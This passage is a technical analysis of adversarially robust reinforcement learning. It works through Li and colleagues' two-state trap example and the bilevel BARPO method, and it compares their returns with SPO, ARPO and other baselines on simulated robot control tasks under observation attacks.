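The agent could try to avoid the swap by changing its behaviour in both states together. Li and colleagues do not work out what happens on this path, but it follows from their rewards and transitions. Let the agent choose $a_1$ with probability $t$ in both states. The observation then makes no difference to its behaviour, so the adversary has no effect. The difference in value between $s_2$ and $s_1$ is

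$$D(t) = \frac{0.6 + 0.35t}{1 - 0.45t}$$

and the average return is

$$F(t) = -1 - 3.5t + (0.59 + 2.61t)\,D(t)$$

| $t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(t)$ | −0.65 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.86 | −0.65 | −0.12 | 1.03 |

The return falls at first because the agent starts giving up reward to reach $s_2$ before it has learned to stay there. The return is lowest near $t = 0.34$ and recovers to its starting level only near $t = 0.63$.

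Every gradual path from "always $a_2$" to "always $a_1$" goes through the dip, because the probability of taking $a_1$ on seeing $s_1$ has to rise from 0 to 1 and so passes 0.34. At that point, the adversary can hold the return to −0.94 or less by always showing $s_1$, which makes the agent take $a_1$ with probability 0.34 whatever the true state.

"Always $a_2$" is a local maximum under the strongest adversary. Near this policy, raising the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ lowers the average return at a rate of 1.82, while raising it in $s_2$ increases the return at a rate of only 0.25. After any small change, the adversary can make the larger of the two probabilities apply in $s_1$, so the loss always outweighs the gain. The gradient at this policy is nonzero, but it points towards negative probabilities, which the agent cannot use. Li and colleagues therefore use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions,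 which extend the zero-gradient test to problems with boundaries, to confirm that the policy is stationary.

This policy's return is only 46% of the way from the worst possible return, −2.09, to the best, 1.03. Li and colleagues use this policy to prove that a stationary policy under ARPO can be fully robust and still achieve less than half of the possible improvement over the worst return.

### Standard training has no such trap here

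Standard training does not face this kind of trap in small problems. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that every stationary policy of the standard objective is approximately optimal when policies store a separate probability for every state and action. The proof requires the starting states to sufficiently cover the states that an optimal policy visits. Starting in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability meets this condition.

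Dadashi and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient on this same problem from three starting points. Progress slowed near deterministic policies, where the gradient becomes very small, but the method eventually reached the optimum. The states, rewards and policies are the same with and without the adversary, so the adversary is what causes training to end in low-return policies.

*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) gives another way to see the difference. It proves that, for any level of return, the policies that earn at least that much without an attack form a connected set. The agent can therefore change gradually from any one of these policies to any other without dropping below that level. The proof assumes a finite problem in which every policy keeps visiting every state, an assumption that holds here.

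Under the strongest adversary, this property fails. The policies that earn at least −0.7 include "always $a_2$" and "always $a_1$", but every path between the two drops to −0.94, so the set has at least two separate pieces.

An adversary that could change only the rewards would not split the set in this way. Zeng and colleagues found that the same connecting path works for every reward function, so if two policies both earn at least −0.7 under every reward the adversary can choose, every policy on the path between them does too. Attacks on observations, however, change how the agent behaves in each state, so a path that is safe under one attack may be unsafe under another.

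### The cut point

Li and colleagues explain the trap differently, through the shape of the set of robust policies. They call a policy robust if the strongest adversary cannot lower its return at all. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the agent chooses $a_1$ on seeing $s_1$ and $s_2$. A policy in the example is robust in either of two cases:

- It behaves the same way in both states, so $p_1 = p_2$.
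- It chooses $a_1$ no more often in $s_2$ than in $s_1$, and $p_2$ is at most about 0.777.

The second case includes the worst policy, which chooses $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. It counts as robust because no attack can make it worse.

Above the threshold of 0.777, trying to leave $s_1$ becomes worthwhile. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ gives 0.35 less immediate reward but raises the chance of reaching $s_2$ by 0.29. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worthwhile only if the value of $s_2$ exceeds that of $s_1$ by at least $0.35/(0.9 \times 0.29) = 1.34$, which requires the agent to choose $a_1$ in $s_2$ at least 77.7% of the time.

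Above the threshold, the only robust policies are those with $p_1 = p_2$, so the set narrows to a line leading to "always $a_1$". The policy $p_1 = p_2 = 0.777$ is a cut point, meaning that removing it splits the set into two parts, one containing "always $a_2$" and the other "always $a_1$". Li and colleagues conclude that ARPO tends to have more isolated stationary policies than SPO.

The dip at 0.34 traps the agent well before it can reach the example's cut point. A policy at the cut point already earns −0.21, well above −0.65, and its return keeps rising if it continues along the line. Training also does not have to stay inside the set of perfectly robust policies, so a narrow passage in that set need not be an obstacle. Dadashi and colleagues noticed a similar bottleneck in the values that policies can achieve, and saw no sign that it slowed ordinary learning.

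Li and colleagues also report that about one third of starting policies in the example ended at the poor solution. They do not say how they chose the starting policies, but the dip makes the figure plausible. A policy that starts with the same probability $t$ in both states will return to "always $a_2$" if $t$ is below 0.34, which is 34% of such policies. The other two thirds reach the best policy, even though the example was built to show the trap.

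### From the example to a general explanation

Li and colleagues extend the idea to larger problems by picturing a landscape in which each policy is a location and its return is the height. The strongest adversary lowers each location by the amount of return that policy loses under attack. Robust policies stay at almost the same height, while fragile ones sink into valleys. A robust policy that was partway up a slope can therefore become the top of a small hill surrounded by fragile policies.

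This account explains why ARPO usually produces policies that are robust but have low returns. The policies that remain are robust, so training tends to end at a robust one. Their returns without an attack can be high or low, because the adversary removes fragile routes to better policies regardless of how good those policies are. Both effects are easy to check in the two-state problem. However, the paper's pictures of larger landscapes are illustrations, and Li and colleagues did not measure the landscape of a robot task.

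### Results on simulated robots

They compared the policies that the two kinds of training produce. For each method and task, they trained 17 agents, chose one with median performance, and tested it with the six attacks on observations. The robustness ratios below are calculated from the returns.

| Task | Natural return: SPO | Natural return: ARPO | Change | Worst-case return: SPO | Worst-case return: ARPO | Ratio: SPO | Ratio: ARPO |
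|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | −32% | 79 | 1001 | −0.974 | −0.524 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | −55% | 336 | 1270 | −0.928 | −0.394 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | −72% | −213 | 1079 | −1.042 | −0.236 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | −68% | −3107 | 1648 | −1.577 | −0.036 |

(The paper prints a 56% drop for Walker2d, but its own returns give 55%.)

ARPO's worst-case return is much higher than SPO's on all four tasks, so its better ratios do not come only from a lower natural return. But ARPO also loses between a third and almost three quarters of the natural return.

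On Humanoid, a simulated human body that is much harder to control, ARPO did not even provide protection. Li and colleagues ran only the four attacks that need less computation there. The ARPO agent earned 551 without an attack and 522 under the worst attack, while the SPO agent earned 5227 and 910. ARPO's better ratio of worst-case to natural return comes from its very low natural return.

On Hopper, the ARPO agent earned 2101 without an attack but 3156 under the critic-based attack, even though that attack is supposed to push it towards low-value actions. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes with a standard error of roughly 80 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The return also rose under the attack on Ant, from 1709 to 1976, and on Walker2d, from 2095 to 2360, though the Walker2d gap is small enough to be noise.

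A policy under attack is itself a policy for the original environment, so the Hopper result means that small changes to the agent's inputs were enough to produce a policy earning 50% more. ARPO's objective counts only the return under the training adversary, so it did not reward finding that policy. The attack may also have relied on a poor estimate of which actions have low value, but even then the agent's natural return was well short of what a slightly different policy could earn.

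### Is a trap the reason for the low returns?

The low returns on robots could have other causes. The best robust policy might earn less than the best standard policy when there is no attack, if the permitted perturbations sometimes change the best action. The network might be unable to represent a policy that is good in both conditions. Or training might be slow and noisy.

Results from other methods count against the first two explanations. With the same network structure, WocaR-PPO earned higher returns than ARPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, both without an attack and in the worst case. So, at least judging by six attacks, better robust policies exist on these tasks and the network can represent them, but ARPO failed to find them. Walker2d is less clear, because WocaR-PPO had twice ARPO's natural return but a somewhat lower worst-case return (1064 against 1270).

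It is still unclear why ARPO failed. Possible causes include a trap like the one in the two-state problem and slow or noisy learning. The failure is harder to explain because the experiments trained against a practical substitute for the theory's strongest adversary. For each state in a batch, this substitute searches for the false observation that most reduces PPO's clipped objective for the action the agent took. It does not plan a sequence of false observations, as the learned SA-RL attack does.

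Li and colleagues describe a schedule that raises the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ linearly from 0 to its final value over the first three quarters of training. If they used this schedule for ARPO too, as their pseudocode suggests, then starting with weak attacks was not enough to prevent the low returns.

### What carries over to large networks

The two-state problem proves that the strongest adversary can create a trap even when both objectives share a best policy. Its returns are exact and it uses no neural network, so neither sampling noise nor a limited network causes the trap. A larger network would not remove it, because the robust return in this problem depends only on $p_1$ and $p_2$, and gradual changes to the weights change both probabilities gradually. Every such path still crosses the dip, although a large enough training step could jump over it.

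For standard training, Zeng and colleagues extended their result to a class of over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than they need. In these networks too, the policies above any given return form a connected set. This rules out isolated low peaks, but the agent could still stall on a plateau or at a saddle point. Agarwal and colleagues' stronger guarantee does not extend to policy classes that may exclude the best policy, and neural networks can be such a class. SPO may therefore also have poor stationary policies on robot tasks.

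One example also cannot show how common such traps are. In the two-state problem, the adversary can disguise every state as every other, but with a small budget on a robot, such as $\epsilon = 0.05$ on Walker2d, it can confuse only states that are close together. A trap would then exist only if reaching better policies required the agent to behave very differently in nearby states, and to lose a lot of return when the adversary confused them. This may be common in some tasks and absent in others. A robot policy can also change in far more ways than a policy with two probabilities, and it needs only one direction of improvement to escape.

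Researchers could test the explanation by taking an ARPO agent and a better robust agent for the same task, gradually changing the weights of one into those of the other, and measuring the robust return along the way. Others have mapped the loss landscapes of adversarially trained image classifiers in a similar way. A dip on one path would be only weak evidence, since another path might avoid it. Starting ARPO from the better agent would be more informative. If ARPO kept that agent's high return but could not reach it from scratch, the problem would be the route training takes. If the return fell back to ARPO's usual level, the cause would more likely be the training objective or the way the algorithm approximates it.

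## How does the bilevel framework move between the two objectives?

The bilevel framework keeps ARPO's nested structure but lets the adversary have a goal of its own. In ARPO, the policy and the adversary compete over one quantity, the agent's return. In a bilevel problem, the outer part (choosing the policy) and the inner part (choosing an adversary for that policy) can optimise different quantities. In the general problem that Li and colleagues set up, the policy maximises $V^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)$ against the adversary $\nu$ that maximises $G(\pi,\nu)$. The choice of $G$ determines what the policy trains against:

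| Objective | Inner goal $G$ | Resulting adversary |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | For example, minus the size of the change to the observation | Leaves every observation unchanged |
| ARPO | $-V^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)$ | Minimises the agent's return |
| BARPO | KL divergence between the policy's action distributions at the true and false states | Changes the agent's behaviour as much as possible |

Each $G$ defines a separate objective, so the framework has no setting that moves gradually from SPO to ARPO, although Li and colleagues say that it interpolates between them. If no permitted perturbation changes the best action, the ordinary optimal policy is best under all of these objectives, and the choice of $G$ mainly affects whether training reaches that policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* also models robust training as a Stackelberg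 game, in which one side commits and the other responds.

### An adversary that ignores reward

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If a policy picks "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with probability 0.1, and a false observation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$.

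In the robot tasks, the policy draws each motor's torque from a bell curve. The network sets the mean $\mu_i$ from the observation, while the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is usually the same in every state. The divergence is then the sum of $(\Delta\mu_i)^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$ over the motors, where $\Delta\mu_i$ is the change in the mean. Shifting one mean by 0.1 when $\sigma = 0.2$ gives 0.125. BARPO's adversary picks the false observation that makes this sum largest in each state:

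$$\nu^{\diamond}(s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

The formula does not include reward, so the adversary needs no estimate of which actions are bad. But it gives more weight to motors with a small $\sigma$. Training tends to reduce a motor's randomness when imprecise movements lower reward, so the weighting may steer the adversary towards movements that matter. The weighting is a rough guide at best, because a movement can be critical in one state and irrelevant in the next.

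The maximal action difference (MAD) attack has the same goal, so BARPO in effect trains against a version of one of the six attacks in its own evaluation. SA-PPO, a training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, searches for the same false observation, then adds the divergence to the loss as a penalty, which discourages every change in behaviour. BARPO instead scores the policy by the return it earns when it acts on the false observation. If a false reading makes a car pass an obstacle safely on the right instead of the left, only SA-PPO penalises the change.

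### How BARPO removes the trap in the two-state problem

BARPO's result on the two-state example from Li and colleagues follows from their numbers, although they do not apply BARPO to it. There, action $a_1$ is best in both states, and ARPO can get stuck at "always $a_2$". The adversary can make either state look like the other. BARPO's adversary always swaps them, because swapping gives the larger KL divergence whenever the policy behaves differently in the two states. The returns below are averages over the two starting states.

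| Action on seeing $s_1$ | Action on seeing $s_2$ | No attack | Strongest adversary | KL adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| $a_2$ | $a_1$ | 0.22 | −2.09 | −2.09 |
| $a_2$ | $a_2$ | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | −2.09 | −2.09 | 0.22 |

BARPO's objective here is the standard objective with the two state labels exchanged, so it has no trap that SPO lacks. Starting from "always $a_2$", the agent can switch to $a_1$ first on seeing $s_1$ and then on seeing $s_2$, and its return under the KL adversary rises from −0.65 to 0.22 to 1.03. The strongest adversary blocks both routes out of "always $a_2$" because it adapts its attack to the policy, whereas the KL adversary makes the same swap whether or not this lowers the agent's return.

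This supports Li and colleagues' claim that a different adversary can make the best policy easier to reach. BARPO is also not always a compromise between SPO and ARPO, since the policy in the last row scores 0.22 under BARPO and −2.09 under both others. An agent following BARPO's route passes through this policy, the worst in the problem without an attack, before reaching the best one.

### What the KL theorem proves

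Li and colleagues justify the KL adversary with a theorem about a different attack. That attack starts at the true state $s$ and takes $K$ gradient steps, each of which lowers the agent's value. If the resulting false observation changes the policy by a small KL divergence $G$, the theorem gives a minimum for the value lost:

$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\ \ge\ \frac{2\delta}{\lambda_{\max}(F)\,K}\;G\ +\ O(G^{3/2})$$

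The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to small changes in the observation, and $\lambda_{\max}(F)$ is its largest eigenvalue. The number $\delta$ comes from a limit on the step size, which must be at most $1/(\lambda_s+\delta)$, where $\lambda_s$ is the largest curvature of the value. The proof has four steps:

1. For a small shift $\vartheta$ in the observation, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\vartheta^{\top}F\vartheta$, which is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}(F)\|\vartheta\|^2$. A shift that produces a divergence of $G$ must therefore have a squared length of at least about $2G/\lambda_{\max}(F)$. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its last step uses the right direction.)
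2. Because of the step-size limit, each step lowers the value by at least $\delta$ times the step's squared length.
3. If $K$ steps add up to a shift $\vartheta$, their squared lengths add up to at least $\|\vartheta\|^2/K$.
4. The total loss is therefore at least $\delta\|\vartheta\|^2/K$, and step 1 turns this into the bound above.

For example, suppose the observation is one number, the mean action is twice that number, and $\sigma = 0.5$, so that $F = (2/0.5)^2 = 16$. Suppose also that the value falls by 0.05 per unit of shift in the observation. Ten gradient steps with step size 0.1 move the observation by 0.05 in total. The KL divergence is then $\tfrac12 \times 16 \times 0.05^2 = 0.02$, and the value falls by $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. With $\delta = 10$, the theorem gives exactly 0.0025.

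If the value instead falls 100 times more slowly, the attack needs a step size of 10 to cover the same distance in ten steps, so $\delta$ drops to 0.1. The KL divergence is still 0.02, but both the loss and the bound are 100 times smaller. The ratio of KL divergence to loss therefore varies with the state and the direction of attack, and a larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss.

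The theorem also assumes that the attack is already moving towards lower value, but BARPO's adversary increases KL divergence instead. For example, suppose a car is on a road with a cliff on its right and an open field on its left. Its mean steering command is $-2$ times its observed position, with $\sigma = 0.2$. Shifting the observed position by 0.05 in either direction changes the command by 0.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.125, but only one of the two shifts steers the car towards the cliff. An attack that lowers value would use that shift. BARPO's adversary could use either, since both give the same divergence, and the other shift could even make the car safer.

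In tests on ordinary PPO agents, attacks designed to change the agent's actions sometimes did much less harm than attacks designed to lower its return. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues' MAD attack, which targets actions, reduced the return only from 4662 to 4507, while the PA-AD attack, which targets return, reduced it to 336. On HalfCheetah, MAD did much more damage, cutting the return from 5048 to 918. Neither attack is guaranteed to find its own optimum, but imperfect search is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Walker2d's.

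A different result, Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound, does link KL divergence to safety. It implies that if no permitted observation changes the policy much, no attack can reduce the return much. But the bound's constant is very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss is about $19{,}800\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, while the return can never fall by more than 200, so the bound is informative only when the largest divergence is below about 0.0002. BARPO doesn't directly keep the divergence small either, since it rewards a high return at the false observation.

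### The stronger claims in the appendix

The theorem covers only attacks that descend the value, so it doesn't show that BARPO's inner problem is approximately equivalent to ARPO's, although Li and colleagues say in their appendix that it does. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they write that the KL adversary "approximates but does not coincide with" the strongest one.

They also rewrite BARPO as a single problem with a penalty:

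$$\max_{\theta,\,\nu^{\diamond}}\ \min_{\nu}\ \ V^{\pi\circ\nu^{\diamond}} + \alpha\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu^{\diamond}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu)\Big]$$

The minimum over $\nu$ gives the largest possible divergence, so the bracket measures how far $\nu^{\diamond}$ falls short of it, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily that shortfall is penalised. But $\nu^{\diamond}$ is now chosen, along with the policy, to maximise the objective. Suppose false observation A has a divergence of 0.50 and leaves a return of 60, while B has a divergence of 0.45 and leaves a return of 100. BARPO's adversary picks A. In the rewritten problem with $\alpha = 100$, B is optimal because it scores $100 - 100 \times 0.05 = 95$, while A scores 60. A is optimal only if $\alpha$ is above 800. If A and B had the same divergence, B would be optimal at every $\alpha$, so ties are settled in the agent's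 favour.

The penalty approach comes from research on general bilevel problems. In *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023) assume that the inner problem is unconstrained and strongly convex, so it has a single solution. BARPO's inner problem meets neither condition, because the adversary must stay within the budget and the negative KL divergence it minimises is concave near the true state. Even under their assumptions, they find that the penalised gradient differs from the true one by an error inversely proportional to the penalty weight, so they raise the weight gradually during optimisation.

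Other work relaxes these assumptions. *First-order penalty methods for bilevel optimization* (2023) covers inner problems with explicit constraints. *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (2023) allows nonconvex inner problems with several solutions, but its convergence guarantee needs an extra error-bound condition on the inner problem. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) drops strong convexity, although its result for constrained inner minimisation still assumes convexity. Li and colleagues say only that $\alpha$ must be sufficiently large, and do not show that BARPO meets any of these conditions.

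The paper also bounds the gap between the penalised objective and the return under another adversary. The bound is small if the two adversaries make the agent behave similarly, which the paper would need to prove for the KL adversary and the strongest one. Part of the bound also grows with $\alpha$, which has to be large for the rewriting to work.

Their claim that BARPO lifts low regions of ARPO's landscape has a firmer basis. No adversary can leave the agent with less than the strongest one does, so

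$$V^{\pi\circ\nu^{\diamond}}(\mu_0)\ \ge\ V^{\pi\circ\nu^{*}}(\mu_0)$$

BARPO's objective is therefore never below ARPO's, and it can fill in a valley there that would block training. But a high BARPO score does not certify robustness, because it is an upper bound on the worst-case return and a safety guarantee requires a lower bound. The gap can be large, as with the two-state policy that scores 0.22 under the KL adversary and −2.09 under the strongest one.

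Li and colleagues also suggest that BARPO's penalty smooths the landscape, because it resembles a Moreau envelope. A Moreau envelope smooths a function by replacing the value at each point with a better value from a nearby point, adjusted by a penalty that grows with the distance between them. BARPO's penalty depends instead on the difference between two KL divergences. Two opposite perturbations can have the same divergence, so exchanging one for the other can incur no penalty, however far apart they are. The resemblance may be a useful starting point for a proof, but it does not prove that the penalty smooths the landscape.

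### BAR-PPO, step by step

BAR-PPO is the version of BARPO that Li and colleagues run on robots. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The current policy collects 2,048 steps of experience with no attack.
2. A value network learns to predict returns from this experience. The algorithm uses it to estimate each action's advantage $\hat{A}$, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state.
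3. For each state, the algorithm searches for the false observation with the largest KL divergence. It takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with random noise. The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum at the true state, where the gradient is zero.
4. The algorithm computes PPO's clipped loss at the false observation, using the action and advantage from step 2, and adds a term that rewards randomness in the policy.
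5. It adds $\kappa$ times this adversarial loss to the ordinary PPO loss and updates the policy, treating the false observations as fixed.

The loss in step 4 divides the new policy's probability of the action at the false observation by the old policy's probability of it at the true state. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.6, and an action with an advantage of 2 contributes $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to the objective, compared with 2 if the ratio were 1. The update therefore makes this good action more likely at the false observation. If the advantage were −2, the usual clipping range of 0.2 would stop the update from changing the probability, because the policy already takes this bad action much less often there. The policy thus learns to prefer the same good actions at nearby observations.

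AR-PPO, the ARPO method in the experiments, differs only in step 3, where its adversary attacks PPO's clipped objective instead of using the KL search. The direction of that attack depends on one sampled action and a noisy estimate of its advantage, whereas the KL search uses neither. If BARPO does better than ARPO, part of the improvement may come from its adversary being steadier rather than weaker.

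**BAR-PPO collects all its experience without an attack**, although the BARPO objective is the return of an agent under attack at every step. It therefore estimates how the agent should respond to a false observation in the states it normally visits, but not in the states an attack would lead it into. A robot that loses its balance after several misleading readings may end up in a posture that never occurred in training. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026), which designs perturbation sets for testing agents, points out that this shift in visited states can depend on the policy's sensitivity and the environment's dynamics. Its method also approximates KL divergence with the Fisher matrix, but adjusts the weight of the divergence for each environment and training algorithm. AR-PPO also collects its experience without an attack, although the version of ARPO in Li and colleagues' convergence theorem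 collects it under attack.

**BAR-PPO also ignores how the adversary will respond to an update.** When the policy changes, the false observation with the largest divergence can change too. For an outer function $f(x,y)$ that depends on an inner solution $y^*(x)$, the full gradient is

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}$$

BAR-PPO keeps only the first term. Kwon and colleagues' formula for the second term contains second derivatives of the inner function, which require a lot of computation. In ARPO, omitting the second term is usually harmless, because the adversary already minimises the return and a small further change in the attack has no first-order effect on it. BARPO's adversary optimises something else, so the second term can matter. Suppose increasing $x$ by 1 raises the return by 1 directly, but also enlarges the perturbation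 by 1, which lowers the return by 2. The full gradient is −1, but BAR-PPO would use +1 and make the policy worse.

This may happen less often than the formula suggests. For small budgets the KL divergence is roughly a bowl, which reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. A small change in the policy usually leaves the maximum at the same corner, so the missing term is zero, but occasionally the maximum jumps to another corner. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues keep the second term in a related problem whose two levels are the policy and its value network. Li and colleagues mention a penalty method as a possible improvement to BAR-PPO.

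### Three settings control the pressure on the policy

The KL goal is only one of the settings that determine how much the adversary affects training. It stays the same throughout.

The weight $\kappa$ also stays fixed during a run. Li and colleagues choose it for each task from 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, which gives the adversarial loss 9%, 23% or 50% of the total weight. Of the settings in BAR-PPO, $\kappa$ comes closest to controlling the trade-off between the standard and robust objectives. On HalfCheetah, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the natural return from 5133 to 3843 and raised the worst-case return from 749 to 3436.

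Mixing the two objectives can also make "always $a_2$" a local maximum again in the two-state problem. SPO and BARPO both lead away from this policy, but in opposite directions. SPO first makes $a_1$ more likely on seeing $s_2$, which raises the return without an attack at a rate of 0.25 and lowers the return under the KL adversary at a rate of 1.82. The combined objective therefore rises only if $\kappa$ is below $0.25/1.82 \approx 0.14$. BARPO's route starts with $s_1$ and raises the combined objective only if $\kappa$ is above about 7.2. The agent can escape with $\kappa = 0.1$, but not with 0.3 or 1.0. Adding the standard objective therefore does not always make the best policy easier to reach, although these figures use exact returns and do not predict how BAR-PPO, which relies on estimates, would behave on a robot.

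The perturbation budget is the only one of the three settings that changes over time. Its linear ramp lasts for the first 732 of 976 iterations on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for the first 3,662 of 4,882 on Ant. For Hopper, where the final budget is 0.075, the budget at iteration $t$ is

$$\epsilon_t = 0.075 \times \min(t/732,\ 1)$$

The budget $\epsilon$ reaches 0.05 halfway through training and averages about 0.047 over the whole run, or 62.5% of its final value. When $\epsilon$ is 0, the false observation equals the true one, so both losses train the policy on unaltered observations. BAR-PPO therefore starts close to SPO and moves towards a mixture of SPO and BARPO as the budget grows. This ramp is an adversary-strength curriculum, but it is not part of the bilevel idea. Li and colleagues took it from the training schedules of SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO without further tuning.

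## Does the bilevel method find better policies in experiments?

In tests on simulated robots, BARPO finds much better policies than ARPO, both with and without an attack. It is less clear that BARPO beats other robust training methods. Li and colleagues report that it has a higher worst-case return than every other method they compared on all five of their tasks. But the margin is small on two of the tasks, each figure comes from a single trained agent, and other researchers have since obtained far higher worst-case returns with some of the competing methods.

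### How the comparison worked

The main tasks are Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each figure comes from a median agent out of 17, as in the comparison of SPO with ARPO. Li and colleagues chose that agent by attacking all 17 with the four attacks that need less compute (random, critic-based, MAD and RS). They then ran the two learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, which need more compute, on the chosen agent alone. On Humanoid, whose observations contain 348 numbers, they used only the first four attacks.

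The experiments compared BARPO with SA-PPO, WocaR-PPO (which also uses a penalty like SA-PPO's) and RADIAL-PPO on the main tasks. RADIAL-PPO, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, calculates limits on how far a permitted perturbation could move the network's output. It then trains on a pessimistic version of PPO's loss, which uses the lowest probability an attack could give to good actions and the highest it could give to bad ones.

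Most agents trained for 2 million steps on the three smaller tasks and 10 million on Ant. RADIAL-PPO trained for 4 million steps on the smaller tasks, following its official code. BARPO takes about twice as long to train as ordinary PPO, and Li and colleagues say the other robust methods take a similar amount of time.

In the table below, "guidance" means the ordinary PPO loss that full BARPO adds to its adversarial loss. "BARPO without guidance" trains on the adversarial loss alone, as ARPO does. Each cell gives the natural return, then the worst-case return. The best baseline is the competing method with the highest worst-case return.

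| Task | PPO | ARPO | BARPO without guidance | BARPO | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3675 / 1037 | 3684 / 1340 | 3518 / 1286 (SA-PPO) |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4287 / 3473 | 4732 / 2699 | 4226 / 1064 (WocaR-PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 3619 / 3337 | 4837 / 3181 | 4723 / 2270 (WocaR-PPO) |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 3647 / 2659 | 5024 / 2825 | 4358 / 2364 (RADIAL-PPO) |
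| Humanoid (four attacks) | 5227 / 910 | 551 / 522 | 6177 / 5871 | 6615 / 6031 | 6315 / 5889 (SA-PPO) |

(For BARPO's worst case on Walker2d, the paper gives 2699 in some tables and 2669 in others. Its robustness ratio of −0.436 matches 2669.)

ARPO and BARPO without guidance differ only in the adversary. Replacing the strongest adversary with the KL adversary roughly doubled the natural return on Walker2d and Ant, and raised it by 75% on Hopper and 156% on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, where ARPO hardly learned to walk, the return rose from 551 to 6177. This is good evidence that the choice of adversary is a large part of why ARPO's natural return is so low.

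The worst-case return also rose a lot on every task except Hopper, where it went from 1001 to 1037. Under the PA-AD attack, the Hopper agent did worse than ARPO's, earning 1060 compared with 1799. On that task, the KL adversary fixed the low natural return but did not make the agent harder to attack.

The full method, BARPO, has a worst-case return 154% higher than the best baseline's on Walker2d, 40% higher on HalfCheetah and 20% higher on Ant, but only 4% higher on Hopper and 2% higher on Humanoid. It gives up little or no natural return compared with ordinary PPO, scoring higher on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. It is still far from robust, since the worst attack removes 34% to 64% of its return on the four main tasks.

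### Guidance restores natural return, and the adversary adds robustness

BARPO differs from plain ARPO in its adversary and its use of guidance. Li and colleagues also trained ARPO with guidance, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The last two columns below show how the natural and worst-case returns change when the KL adversary replaces the strongest one.

| Task | ARPO with guidance | Change of adversary, no guidance | Change of adversary, with guidance |
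|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3699 / 1130 | +1574 / +36 | −15 / +210 |
| Walker2d | 4206 / 2496 | +2192 / +2203 | +526 / +203 |
| HalfCheetah | 4997 / 1086 | +2207 / +2258 | −160 / +2095 |
| Ant | 5390 / 1185 | +1938 / +1011 | −366 / +1640 |
| Humanoid (four attacks) | 6035 / 5637 | +5626 / +5349 | +580 / +394 |

Without guidance, the KL adversary adds around 2,000 points of natural return on each of the four main tasks. With guidance, most of that benefit disappears, because guidance alone brings ARPO's natural return close to BARPO's or above it. The KL adversary still improves worst-case return, by a large amount on HalfCheetah and Ant. On HalfCheetah, guidance raised ARPO's natural return from 1412 to 4997 but left its worst-case return almost unchanged at 1086.

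On Humanoid, either change by itself was enough to raise the worst-case return more than tenfold. The return was 522 for plain ARPO, 5637 for ARPO with guidance and 5871 for BARPO without guidance.

Li and colleagues conclude that ARPO with guidance still gets stuck at policies with low returns. That conclusion doesn't fit its natural returns, which are higher than BARPO's on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. If it is getting stuck, it is at policies that do well without an attack and badly under one, which is the opposite of what plain ARPO finds. A simpler possibility is that the ordinary loss dominates training and the adversarial loss adds only a little protection.

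Guidance has a drawback for BARPO as well. It lowered the worst-case return from 3473 to 2699 on Walker2d and from 3337 to 3181 on HalfCheetah, but raised it on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. Someone who expected frequent attacks on Walker2d might prefer the version without guidance, which loses only 19% of its return at worst.

### Penalising change or training on the changed observation

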